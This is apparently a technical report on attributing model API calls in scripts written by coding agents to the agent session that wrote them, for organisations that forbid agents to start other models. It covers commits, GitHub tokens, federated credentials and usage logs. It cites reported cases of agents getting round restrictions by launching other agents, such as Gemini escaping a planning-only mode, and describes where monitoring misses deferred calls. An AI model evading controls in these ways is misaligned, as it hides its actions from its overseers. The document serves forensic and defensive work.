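# Tracing model API usage back to the agent-written code that caused it

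## Deferred model calls and the chain from a logged call to its author

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model writes and changes code by running commands, reading the results and trying again until it finishes a task. The agent edits files in a repository, a shared store of a project's code, and saves each set of edits as a commit, an identifiable version that records an author and a time. It then usually opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commits to the main version of the code, which a person reviews and merges. A build pipeline then runs automated jobs that test, package and run the code, some after every change and some on a schedule.

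Code can also use a model through a model API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. Model developers run the models on their own servers and charge for access by the token, a word fragment a few characters long. Each request includes a secret credential, such as an API key, that identifies the account to bill.

An agent can therefore cause model calls that it doesn't make itself. A deferred model call is a request to a model made by code that runs after the agent that wrote it has finished. For example, an agent might write a script that calls a model API, and a pipeline might run that script hours or weeks later. In most companies, finding out what caused such a call is an accounting problem, but it becomes a safety problem if the organisation had told the agent not to use other models.

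### Why organisations forbid agents to start other agents

A spawn ban forbids an agent to start, create or delegate to other models or agents. Imposing one usually means turning off delegation, which vendors supply as a normal feature. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes five that can start sub-agents to work on several files at once or hand a subtask to a helper with different tools. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains how to block a built-in type of sub-agent by adding it to a list of denied permissions. In the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, a sub-agent that has reached a configured depth in the chain of delegation loses the tool for starting further sessions.

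The reasons for a ban concern permissions, money and the ability to stop agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and so configures and launches a second agent to take it on its behalf. It also describes sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent may be competent to do a task and still know too little to decide which other agents to trust, so its power to pass permissions on may need separate limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that agents which start processes or call paid APIs can exceed a budget in ways that become visible only after they have incurred a significant cost.

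The most serious concern is what the evaluation organisation METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside four large AI developers and judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. A script that calls a model to generate a paragraph of text is far from a rogue deployment, but a company that cannot trace that harmless script would be no better able to trace a harmful one.

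### What monitoring of the agent misses

The controls just described apply to the agent's delegation tools but not to its ability to write files, which a coding agent almost always needs. Even a restricted role may be able to do more than its name suggests. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that the planning role in the coding agent OpenCode cannot use its file-editing tools on most paths but can still use the command line.

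The agent's own log also doesn't establish what its code does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs a helper script, the log records the command but not the files the script reads or the hosts it contacts. The paper proposes running the agent in an isolated environment and recording, from outside, the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it executes. If an agent under a spawn ban tested its new script before committing it, this monitoring would detect the connection to the model provider immediately.

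If an agent writes a script but never runs it, AgentSpy can record only the file's text. AgentSpy stops recording when the agent's run ends, and the system then shuts the environment down. Bühler and colleagues call their evidence complete at the operating system boundary, which is true while the recording lasts, but the recording doesn't cover a pipeline job that starts later on another machine. Kernel-level tools that track processes and files, such as *Agent-Warden* (2026), would also need to be present on that machine.

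Delay can make model calls hard to trace even within a single product. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that scheduled jobs in OpenClaw can run in isolated sessions, separate from the main conversation history, and can use different models. Someone who read only the main conversation could miss both the later run and the model it used.

### A reported case of an agent starting another

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists a case in which Google's Gemini was working in a coding environment in a planning-only mode. It reportedly got round the restriction by starting a separate agent that had write permission, in order to make code changes. The study also lists an agent named JARVIS, which created a new agent, VISION, and deployed it on cloud infrastructure without asking its user.

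The evidence consists of posts on the social network X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, each with an image or a link to a shared chat. A fast language model filtered these down to 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents. The study gives no separate score for the Gemini case, but 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, which the scoring guide reserves for clear evidence that is partial, shows only minor behaviour, or raises doubts about credibility.

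The scoring seems sound. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human consensus (a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) slightly better than two expert reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). But neither a person nor a model can establish from a screenshot whether the image is genuine, which permissions were in force, or what the user had said earlier. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that doctored images, exaggeration and plain malfunction remain possible. The Gemini case is best taken as a plausible user report that this happened once. It gives no rate, and it concerns an agent started during a session, so monitoring the session could have found it. The same observatory has since recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026), and these also depend on people posting to X.

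METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, but in none did it take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. As METR acknowledges, the catalogue can only include incidents that somebody noticed, so it offers some reassurance that session logs are reliable evidence but doesn't guarantee it.

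### A script that runs at 02:00

The report uses an invented example from here on. An organisation runs a coding agent under a spawn ban. On Monday the agent writes a script that produces a daily report. One function in the script sends the day's figures to a model API and pastes the reply into the report. The agent opens a pull request and its session ends. A person merges the change at 15:00 that day. A pipeline job runs the script at 02:00 each night, and each run uses 50,000 model tokens. The first deferred call happens on Tuesday, eleven hours after the merge, and a week of runs uses 350,000 tokens.

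According to *Events that trigger workflows*, a reference page for GitHub's automation service, a scheduled job runs on the latest commit of the repository's default branch. If a colleague merges an unrelated fix on Wednesday afternoon, the job on Thursday morning runs the colleague's commit. That is the deployed commit, the version of the code that was running when the call was made. The introducing commit, the change that first made the code or configuration issue the call, is still the agent's from Monday. An investigator who stops at the deployed commit will question the wrong person. GitHub also warns that scheduled jobs can start late when load is high, including at the start of every hour. A request from the 02:00 job may well be logged some minutes after two, so matching on time alone is imprecise.

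### Six claims between a log line and a finding

The investigation normally works backwards from a line in a usage record, such as one showing a time early on Tuesday morning, a credential and 50,000 tokens. Getting from that line to a finding of covert use requires six claims. Covert use is model use that breaks the agent's instructions and that nobody disclosed or approved. In the table, a workload is one running program or job, and a gateway is a server that relays and logs an organisation's model requests.

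| Claim | What has to be true | Records that bear on it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | A model request happened | Usage records of the provider, cloud or gateway | 50,000 tokens shortly after 02:00 on Tuesday |
| Workload | This workload made the request | The credential, the pipeline's run log | The report job, and no other user of the same key |
| Commit | This commit introduced the call | The deployed version, the repository's history | The change merged on Monday at 15:00 |
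| Session | An agent wrote the commit in this session | Commit details, the session's own record | The agent's run on Monday |
| Instruction | The agent's instructions forbade the call | The instructions as they stood on Monday | The spawn ban and its exact wording |
| Non-disclosure | Nobody was told of the call or approved it | The pull request, review comments, tickets, recorded exceptions | Whatever people and the agent wrote before the merge |

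Each claim in the table presupposes the ones above it, so uncertainty accumulates. An investigator who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims, given that the earlier ones are true, should be only about 74 per cent sure of all six (0.95⁶). Strong evidence for a claim near the top does not make up for weak evidence lower down. For example, the provider's invoice may prove that the call happened without showing which of a dozen programs made it.

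Logs give progressively less direct evidence of the call, the workload, the commit and the session. Usage records of the call come from the party that served the request. A credential can point to a single job, most clearly when the job obtains a short-lived one through workload identity federation, or to several jobs if they share a key. Identifying the session relies partly on the agent's own record of what it did. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, insist on keeping such reports separate from what a machine independently observed. A command that an agent declared may never have run, and observing that a process contacted a model server is not enough to identify the agent action that caused it.

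Wong and Chen's system shows that a careful method can still produce false links. It links an agent's command to a running process only when a limited search finds exactly one candidate, and it labels even that link as inferred. In deliberate tests, it correctly made no link when the search found several candidates. When evidence was missing, however, the search sometimes found only one candidate where there were more, and the system made the link. Someone who searches the organisation's repositories, finds one script that calls a model and concludes that it made the call at 02:00 could make the same mistake, because the list of repositories may be incomplete. Wong and Chen observe that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit unknown, since it blames one agent for what another did. This is a good reason to report the six claims separately and allow "unknown" as an answer to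 each.

No usage log can settle the instruction claim, because the request at 02:00 would be byte-for-byte identical whether the organisation had forbidden it, allowed it or never considered it. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues more generally that audit logs and request traces record local actions effectively but lack what is needed to reconstruct who delegated which authority to whom. A working credential doesn't settle the claim either. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that a system's permissions can formally authorise an action that still violates what the organisation intended. The investigator needs the text of the ban in force on Monday, the task that someone gave the agent, and the names of those entitled to make exceptions.

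*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests software on a similar task, finding the source of an agent's action. Different questions about the same action have different sources. When a customer-service agent cancels a flight, the decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's original request. Given the full history of a run and a specific question, the system picked the right source 64.5 per cent of the time, against 60.4 per cent for the best frontier model in the comparison. That is accurate enough to suggest where a person should look, but not to support an accusation, even when the complete history is available.

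Non-disclosure is also hard to establish because the investigator has to show that something is absent. That means deciding where a disclosure would have appeared (the pull request, the commit message, a ticket, a chat channel) and searching those places. The merge at 15:00 shows that a person accepted the change, but it is much weaker evidence that the person knew about the model call inside it. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until review becomes reflexive, and they advise organisations to track figures such as approvals per hour and the time a reviewer spends on each. Those figures would help here, because a merge forty seconds after the agent opened a long pull request is poor evidence that anyone considered its contents.

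Covert use, as defined above, does not require an intention to hide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use "covertness" more narrowly, for activities, objectives or capabilities "being concealed or obfuscated from human oversight". An agent that failed to mention the call would meet the definition of covert use but might not meet theirs. The broader definition suits the evidence, because an organisation can establish an omission from its records far more readily than a motive.

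### When a change triggers a call

The commit claim raises a causal question. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. The pipeline's log establishes that a certain version of the code was running when the call went out. That the agent's change triggered the call is a further claim, about influence.

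A change triggered a call if the call would not have happened without the change, with everything else the same. For repeated calls, the change accounts for N₁ − N₀ of them, where N₁ is the number of calls in some period with the change in place and N₀ is the number there would have been without it. In the example, N₀ is zero and N₁ is one per night, so Monday's commit accounts for every call. The investigator can often test this by running the version from just before the change on the same inputs in an isolated environment and watching for outgoing requests. The result is only approximate if data, libraries or settings have changed since.

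Liu and colleagues compare an agent's action with an alternative that lacks only the element in question, and the same approach helps with code. The right comparison for Monday's script is the same script without its request to the model. Removing the whole script would also remove the call, but that comparison wouldn't separate the decision to use a model from the decision to write a report, and the ban concerns only the use of a model.

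Suppose a person wrote the nightly model call last year, and on Monday the agent only changed its schedule from once a night to once an hour. The repository's history still attributes the line containing the request to the person, so checking that line alone would miss the agent's role. N₀ is one call a day and N₁ is 24, so subtracting N₀ from N₁ attributes 23 daily calls to the agent's edit, along with 1.15 million of the 1.2 million daily tokens. The 02:00 call would have happened anyway. The schedule edit is the introducing commit for the additional calls. Whether it broke the ban is less clear, because the agent increased an existing use of a model, and a rule about starting or delegating may not cover that.

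Library updates are harder, because the organisation's own code may not mention a model. For example, the agent moves the script to a newer version of a charting library, and the new version sends data to a model to write captions. The call would not happen without the update, so the update passes the test. But the agent may not have known about the call, and the session record may show that it never read the library's release notes. Some projects also accept any recent version of a library automatically. The pipeline can then fetch the new release overnight without any commit to the repository, so a search for an introducing commit from that day will fail.

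Too many things pass the test in this case. The old commit that first added the library passes, since without it the job would never have fetched the new release. So do the merge by a person and the decision to give the job a working key. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, and they hold that it can be attributed only to the participants together. The test can also miss causes. If two separate changes would each have produced the call, removing either one leaves the call in place and the test wrongly clears both, so the investigator has to remove them together. A counterfactual can show that a change made a difference, but it can't rank the changes that did or establish who should answer for them.

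A feature that a person requested passes the test just as one that the agent added secretly does. Suppose a manager told the agent on Monday to add a summary written by a model. The commit triggered the call, and the session record will show that the agent wrote the commit, but the use wasn't covert because the manager knew about it. If only the security team had the authority to lift the ban, the call may still be a breach, and the manager is largely responsible for it.

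Much the same holds when nobody asked for the call but the agent declared it. For example, the agent might write in the pull request that the script will send the day's figures to a model every night and use about 50,000 tokens. If the reviewer read this and merged, the organisation approved the call, even if unwisely. If the reviewer merged without reading it, it is doubtful that the organisation approved the call, but the agent still disclosed it, so the use was not covert. It is harder to judge whether a call was disclosed when the description omits it but the changed code plainly contains it. Some organisations will count the code as disclosure because they hold reviewers responsible for every line. A stricter standard, and one fairer to a tired reviewer, is that someone must have stated the model use in words where the reviewer would ordinarily look. An organisation should choose between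 these standards before an incident, because the choice determines whether such a call counts as covert.

### Model-backed features and further agents

The report script requests text from a model and pastes in the reply, and it is unclear whether a spawn ban is meant to cover this. Read literally, a rule against starting or delegating to other models or agents covers even one request for a summary. But many of the reasons for the rule concern agents, and ordinary software now has many model-backed features, such as search, translation and captions.

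Reid and colleagues give a workable definition of an agent as a system that runs in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts on its environment with tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A single prompt has no such loop, and neither does a fixed sequence of prompts that runs the same way each time. By this standard, the report script is a model-backed feature. Running it would launch an agent if the model's replies decided what the program did next.

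Scheduled jobs can cross this line without any visible change from outside. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, distinguishes scheduled tasks that run a fixed script and use no tokens, tasks that start a full agent, and hybrids in which a script prepares data and passes it to an agent. A hybrid version of the report job might collect the day's figures as before, then pass them to an agent with access to the company's email and an instruction to follow up on anything unusual. The job's name, schedule and key could all stay the same.

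An investigator could not tell the difference from the token count either, since 50,000 tokens could be one long document or twenty short turns of a loop. The pattern of requests is more informative, because a loop tends to produce a series of requests in which the later ones contain the results of earlier actions, whereas a summary needs only one request. The surest evidence is the code at the deployed commit, which shows whether the program feeds the model's output back into tools. The distinction matters most for the instruction claim, because a single summary request is enough to break a ban on models, but the investigator has to find a loop to show that a ban on agents alone was broken.

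## Identifying the workload that made the call

A usage record shows which credential a program presented, and the investigator has to work out which programs could have presented it. The credential may be an API key or may belong to a service account, a named non-human identity that workloads use to act.

### Static keys and federated credentials

An API key is a secret string that the provider accepts until someone deletes or disables it. A request with a valid key proves that the sender had the string, but not who the sender was, because a copy works as well as the original. Suppose an administrator created a key for the report job and stored it only in that job's settings. The key is then a dedicated credential, meaning that only one workload uses it. Finding it in a usage record is good evidence that the report job made the call, provided nobody has copied the key, which can't be determined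 from the request.

Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key. The system that runs the job signs a token describing it, and the model provider exchanges that token for a short-lived credential. The provider can then identify the particular workload, rather than only confirm that the caller holds a key, because an issuer the organisation chose to trust has vouched for that workload. Anthropic made federation generally available on 17 June 2026 on its Claude Platform, the service through which programs call its models. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), which announced the release, describes giving each workload its own service account instead of a shared API key.

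Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the main documentation page, describes an API key as a credential and a service account as an identity that has credentials. One service account can use both federated tokens and its own static key. A record under the account's name can therefore be attributed to a federated workload only if the account has no static key.

### The exchange on the Claude Platform

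An administrator first sets up an issuer entry, a service account and a federation rule. The issuer entry identifies the system whose signatures Anthropic should trust and gives the location of the public keys for checking them. The service account is the identity that the workload will act as. The federation rule allows a workload to act as that service account if it presents a token from that issuer with certain contents.

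If the report job runs on GitHub's automation service, the exchange then goes as follows.

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub supplies one only if the workflow file, which defines the job, grants permission to request it.
2. Anthropic's client library sends the token to Anthropic, with the identifiers of the organisation, the service account and the federation rule.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the token's contents with the rule.
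4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token that acts as the service account.
5. The library attaches the access token to each model request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The client has to name the rule, and Anthropic doesn't search for another one that fits. A rule can require an exact subject (the token's main description of the workload) or only the beginning of one. It can also require an exact audience (the service the token is meant for), exact values in other fields, or a logical expression over all of them. A token has to meet every condition in the rule. Anthropic's *WIF reference* adds that the platform rejects a rule that checks only the audience, since it would accept every token from the issuer.

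The rule also limits what the workload can do. The default scope allows it to send ordinary model requests and use Anthropic's Managed Agents service, including its sessions. A narrower, inference-only scope excludes Managed Agents. This matters for a spawn ban because a workload with the narrower scope could not have started an agent through that service, though it could still have run one by looping over ordinary model requests in its own code.

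Setting up federation requires an administrator or owner role, so a rule written specifically for the report job is evidence that someone with authority expected the job to call a model. Covert use is more plausible if the job relied on a leftover key or an older rule broad enough to cover the new script. The rule's history still needs checking, because the agent's pull request might have added the rule along with the script. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* explains how this could happen in organisations that keep their rules as code and let an automated job apply them.

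### How long the tokens last

Two limits determine how long an access token lasts on the Claude Platform. One is the lifetime in the federation rule, which can be anything from 60 to 86,400 seconds (24 hours). It defaults to 3,600 seconds, although the setup wizard fills in 600. The other is twice the time that the identity token has left when the exchange happens. The smaller limit applies, but Anthropic never issues an access token for less than 60 seconds. In seconds, the lifetime is

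L = max(60, min(T, 2R)),

where T is the lifetime in the rule and R is the remaining life of the identity token.

GitHub's identity tokens expire about five minutes after GitHub issues them, according to Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions*, so R is at most about 300 and L at most about 600, even if the rule allows 24 hours. If the report job fetches its identity token and then spends two minutes collecting the day's figures before its first model request, R falls to 180 and the access token lasts six minutes. For an access token to last 24 hours, the identity token would need at least 12 hours left, but Anthropic rejects identity tokens with a total lifetime of more than an hour unless the organisation raises that limit for the issuer.

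These lifetimes matter because anyone who holds the access token can use it until it expires, so for a few minutes it has the same weakness as a static key. The issuer vouched for the workload that asked for the exchange. A request sent six minutes later very likely came from the same workload, but it could have come from another program if the job had passed on its access token.

The exchanges also show roughly how long a job kept using the model. The client library makes the first exchange when the program sends its first request, and it tries to renew the access token two minutes before expiry. With ten-minute tokens, a job that calls the model steadily will make an exchange about every eight minutes. By default, Anthropic accepts each GitHub token only once, so every successful exchange requires a new GitHub token. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the number of requests, however,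 because a job can send one request or thousands after a single exchange.

### How OpenAI's version differs

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It calls the issuer entry a Workload Identity Provider and the rule a service account mapping. The client names the provider and the service account it wants, and OpenAI looks for enabled mappings between them. It issues an access token only if exactly one matches.

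The larger difference is in token lifetimes. Under OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, an access token lasts at most an hour and expires no later than the identity token exchanged for it. For a GitHub job, this makes OpenAI's limit about half of Anthropic's.

| | Claude Platform | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for the trusted issuer | Federation issuer | Workload Identity Provider |
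| Rule that links it to a service account | Federation rule, which the client names | Service account mapping, which OpenAI looks up |
| What the rule can check | Subject, audience, other fields, or a logical expression | Fields of the token, or values computed from them |
| Longest possible access token | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Longest with a new GitHub token | About 10 minutes | About 5 minutes |

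OpenAI advises customers to use a dedicated identity for each application or workload, but it limits an organisation to 50 providers with 50 mappings each. A company with several hundred pipeline jobs therefore could not give every job its own service account under a single provider entry for GitHub. It would have to add more entries or let some jobs share an account.

OpenAI also accepts a client certificate in place of a signed token when issuing an access token. The access token isn't tied to that certificate, but the workload must present an accepted certificate with each request, so a copied access token is less useful to a program without its own certificate.

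### Reading a GitHub token

An identity token consists of a signature and a list of fields, called claims in the underlying standard, OpenID Connect. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* describes most of the fields below. The last column gives invented values for the report job's run on Tuesday.

| Field | Meaning | In Tuesday's run |
|---|---|---|
| repository | The repository where the workflow runs | example-org/reports |
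| ref | The branch or tag that triggered the run | refs/heads/main |
| sha | A commit identifier, discussed below | The newest commit on main |
| workflow | The workflow's name | Daily report |
| workflow_ref | The path and branch of the workflow file | The report workflow's file, on main |
| actor | The account that initiated the run | An account that GitHub associates with the schedule |
| event_name | The kind of event that triggered the run | schedule |
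| run_id | The identifier of the run | A long number |
| run_attempt | Which attempt at the run this is | 1 |
| check_run_id | The identifier of the current job within the run | Another long number |

The run identifier is the most useful of these because an investigator can use it to find the pipeline's log, which shows the job's steps and their output. If someone retried Tuesday's run on Friday, the run identifier would stay the same and the attempt number would go up. Anyone matching by date alone would look for a Friday run and might pick the wrong one.

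The actor field is easy to misread as the author of the code. Nightly runs start automatically, so the account in that field may belong to someone who has never seen the script. When a person starts a run, the field identifies that person, but someone else or an agent may have written the code.

People can rename workflows, and two files can share a workflow name, so OpenAI recommends checking the workflow file's path instead of the workflow's name in any rule that grants significant access. Repository names are also unreliable, because a new owner can take over an abandoned organisation name and recreate a repository under its old name. For this reason, GitHub includes permanent owner and repository numbers in the token's subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format unless someone opts in, renames them or transfers them. GitHub's tokens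 also contain the numbers as separate fields, which are safer than names for an investigation that looks back several months.

### Which commit the sha identifies

The sha field seems to link a model call directly to the code behind it. Anthropic's sample GitHub token includes the field, but GitHub's reference doesn't list it in the table of fields, so its meaning has to be inferred from how GitHub chooses the commit for each kind of event.

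For a push to a branch, the sha is that of the newest commit in the push. For a scheduled run, it is that of the latest commit on the default branch, according to GitHub's page on workflow events. For a pull request, GitHub normally makes a temporary commit that merges the proposed branch into its target and runs the workflow on that, so the sha may match neither the agent's own commit nor anything that later reaches the main branch. An organisation can check all three cases with a GitHub debugging tool that requests a token during a run and prints its fields.

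In the example, Tuesday's sha is the head of the main branch after Monday's merge, and Thursday's is the colleague's unrelated fix. Each identifies the deployed commit, but the investigator still has to search backwards through the repository's history from there to find the commit that introduced the code.

The sha also may not identify the deployed commit, because a step in the job can fetch and run code from a different branch or repository. Reusable workflows, which are workflow files that several repositories call, cause a similar problem. If the report job used one, the instructions that make the model call might be in the shared file, outside the repository that the token identifies. GitHub provides that file's commit in a separate field, job_workflow_sha. For ordinary steps, the pipeline's log usually shows which version the job fetched, and if that version differs from the sha, the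 log is better evidence of what ran.

### What the provider keeps after an exchange

All of these fields reach the provider during the exchange, but a customer may not be able to read them afterwards. According to Anthropic's announcement, the customer's audit logs record every exchange and request under the service account. The announcement doesn't list which fields of the identity token those records include.

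One of the two places customers can look is the authentication history, a page in Anthropic's web console that shows attempted exchanges and why any failed, for example because the subject didn't match the rule or the program had already used the identity token. The reason appears only there. The program receives the same error whatever went wrong, so that nobody can work out a rule's conditions by trial and error.

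These failures could give a defender unusually early warning. If the agent's script tries to use the organisation's federation from a job that the federation rule does not cover, the exchange fails and no model call follows, so the usage records stay empty. The history would still show the refused attempt from the first night. However, the history is incomplete because malformed requests leave no entry, and a refusal with no matching entry usually means that Anthropic didn't recognise the rule's identifier. The warning is also only useful if somebody is monitoring the page.

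The other place is the Compliance API, through which a customer's security software can collect activity records. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists an event for each attempt by a federated workload to exchange a token, so the software could raise an alert on refused attempts without anyone opening the console. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* explains that the API does not log model requests and starts logging only once the organisation enables it, so turning it on after an incident will not recover records of that incident. Anthropic keeps the records for six years, according to its *Design your compliance integration*. For model requests, the investigator has to turn to usage reports.

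The *WIF reference* describes the reasons for refusal that the history shows, but doesn't list the token fields the history keeps. Running one test exchange and opening the resulting records in both places would show which fields are there. Until that test shows otherwise, an investigator should plan on having the time, the service account and the outcome, but not the sha.

OpenAI's audit log is less likely to help with individual exchanges, because OpenAI describes it as a record of administrative and configuration events. Its listed event types include creating, changing and deleting providers and mappings, which can help show who allowed a workload to use a service account, and when.

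If the provider doesn't keep the token's fields, a successful exchange proves only that the token met the rule's conditions. Anthropic's sample rule for GitHub specifies the repository and the main branch but not the workflow, so an exchange under that rule could have come from any workflow on that branch. If the rule also required the path of the report job's workflow file, the exchange could only have come from that workflow. An organisation can therefore compensate for a sparse log with narrower rules, provided they are in place before the incident.

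### Joining the exchange to the pipeline's log

Without the run identifier or the sha, the investigator has to match the exchange to a run by time and service account. Suppose the authentication history shows a successful exchange at 02:09:12 on Tuesday under a service account named daily-report. The federation rule shows which repository and workflow can use that account. The pipeline's log shows the workflow's only run that night started late, at 02:07:40, and finished at 02:12:05. The exchange falls inside that run, and the run's record gives the deployed commit.

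The join is less certain if the investigator has only a usage record. The program could have obtained its access token at any point in the preceding L seconds, so the search has to cover exchanges and runs from that whole period. In this example, a request at 02:14 would deserve attention because the job had already ended. A wrong clock or delayed logging might explain it, but it could also mean that the access token was used outside the job.

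Matching by time works well for a job that runs once a night, but less well for one that runs after every change, even with a dedicated credential, because the credential identifies the workload and not the run. If a job runs 30 times a day for six minutes each time, spread randomly round the clock, an average of 0.125 runs are in progress at any moment. The chance that another run overlaps a given exchange is then about 12 per cent (1 − e^−0.125). If all 30 runs fall within an eight-hour working day, the average rises to 0.375 and the chance to about 31 per cent. If overlapping runs have different deployed commits, the investigator can identify the workload with confidence but not the version.

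A better solution is to have the pipeline record the link when a job requests an identity token. A step that the platform team controls can log the run identifier, the sha and the time. It should never log the token itself, since OpenAI warns against logging either the GitHub token or the access token it is exchanged for. The agent-written script should not produce this record, because the evidence would then depend on the code being investigated. Pipeline logs also need to be kept for as long as an investigation might require, because six years of exchange records are of little use for this purpose if the matching run logs were deleted after a few months.

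### Production services

Code in production often runs outside any pipeline, so there is no GitHub token to decode. Many organisations use Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs, called containers, across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes can issue its own signed tokens, which the Claude Platform and OpenAI both accept. One of Anthropic's sample subjects is `system:serviceaccount:prod:worker`, which denotes the service account "worker" in the cluster's "prod" area. The federation rule maps this Kubernetes service account to a separate service account at the model provider.

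The subject for a Kubernetes service account contains no repository or commit, and every container that runs under the account shares it. To find the deployed commit, the investigator needs the deployment records, which show which container image was running at the time and which commit it came from. During a gradual release, the old and new versions may run at the same time under one identity for several minutes. Registering each cluster as a separate issuer, as Anthropic advises, at least keeps production apart from testing.

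SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, works across different kinds of infrastructure. Software such as SPIRE issues each workload a signed token containing a name the organisation chose, which can be as broad or narrow as it likes. OpenAI accepts these tokens if they include an issuer and a time of issue, neither of which the standard requires. A SPIFFE name doesn't normally change with each release, so deployment records are needed here too.

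### Where the identity stops

GitHub issues its token to a job, and a job can contain many programs. Any step can request identity tokens from the job's token address until the job ends. Suppose the nightly job already had an approved step that used a model to translate the report, and on Monday the agent added its summary script as another step. Both steps would get access in the same way and appear under the same service account, so an investigator could not tell the approved calls from the new ones in the exchange log. The same problem arises when a library calls a model without the script author's knowledge, because the library uses the identity of the job that loaded it.

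An organisation can narrow this by splitting the work into separate jobs. GitHub lets a workflow grant the permission for identity tokens to a single job, so the translation step could run in its own job, and only that job would have the permission. If two jobs need a model, they can refer to different GitHub environments, which are named deployment targets such as "production". The environment's name then appears in the token's subject, so separate rules can map the jobs to separate service accounts. This takes some effort, and programs within the same job still share an identity.

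Anthropic's documentation warns that federated authentication is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the token. GitHub is well placed to know which repository, workflow and run it started, but less well placed to know what happened on the machine afterwards, particularly when the organisation supplies the machine. GitHub's tokens include a field that shows whether the job ran on GitHub's machine or a customer's, and an investigator should give somewhat less weight to a token exchange from a customer's machine that several projects share. With a Kubernetes cluster, the organisation may run the identity provider itself, in which case the investigator also has to trust the people who administer the cluster.

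Finally, the investigator needs the rule as it was at the time of the exchange. If someone narrowed the rule on Wednesday to cover only the report workflow, an investigator who read it on Friday might wrongly conclude that no other workflow could have made Tuesday's exchange. Anthropic's activity feed has events for when rules are created and updated, but the creation event omits any conditions on individual token fields and any logical expression. An organisation that keeps its rules as code can recover the missing conditions from the repository's history, as long as nobody has edited the rules by hand in the console.

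## What providers, clouds and gateways record

A token exchange shows that a workload obtained access to a model, but not what it did with that access. To find that out, an investigator needs usage records, which differ in how finely they divide activity and in whom they identify. A usage report totals tokens over fixed periods called time buckets, a request log has one entry per request, and a bill shows charges. An audit log covers administrative events, such as someone creating a key.

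| Record | Smallest unit | Identity fields | Prompt text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage report | A time bucket, as short as one minute | Key, user or service account, workspace or project | No | Individual requests, and the program behind the credential |
| Request log | One request | Credential, network address, any labels the caller added | Only if someone chose to store it | Requests sent before logging began or by another route |
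| Bill | Usually one day's charge for one item | Workspace or project, sometimes the key | No | The time of day |
| Audit log | One event | The person, key or system that acted | No | Model requests on the Claude Platform, though Amazon's audit log includes them |

### Anthropic's usage report

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes token totals in buckets of one minute, one hour or one day. A customer can filter or group them by fields such as API key, workspace and model. One response covers at most a day of one-minute buckets (1,440), a week of hourly buckets (168) or a month of daily buckets (31). An investigator who doesn't know when the calls began can use the daily totals to find the first day with unexpected tokens, then request that day's totals by minute.

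Suppose the report script uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its 50,000 tokens are 48,000 input and 2,000 output. The minute-by-minute report for Tuesday would show them at about 02:09, just after the token exchange and while the job was running.

Anthropic's report uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) for its buckets, so it can count a call under a different day from the local one. If the organisation's clocks are three hours ahead of UTC, a call made at 02:09 on Tuesday appears in the daily total for Monday, because it was 23:09 on Monday in UTC. Monday is also the day of the agent's session, so an investigator might mistake a deferred call for something the agent did while it was running.

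The report also doesn't count requests, only tokens and web searches, so 50,000 tokens in one minute could come from one request or several. The report does separate cached input from uncached input, which gives a hint. An agent loop usually resends the earlier conversation at every turn, and if the program uses caching, much of its input appears as cache reads. A single request for a summary would more likely show 48,000 uncached tokens and no cache reads. This is weak evidence, because a loop that doesn't use caching would also show only uncached input.

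The API key field is empty for requests from the playground, which replaced the Workbench in August 2026 as the page for trying out prompts in Anthropic's console. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report*, the field is also empty whenever the query didn't group by key. An investigator who finds tokens with no key should therefore repeat the query grouped by key before suspecting a hidden caller. An empty workspace field can mean that the usage belongs to the organisation's default workspace.

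An unfamiliar service account can also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic reports usage from some Managed Agents sessions under a service account that it manages and that doesn't appear in the customer's list. Under a spawn ban, this entry still deserves attention because it shows that an agent session ran on Anthropic's service.

### What the cost report adds

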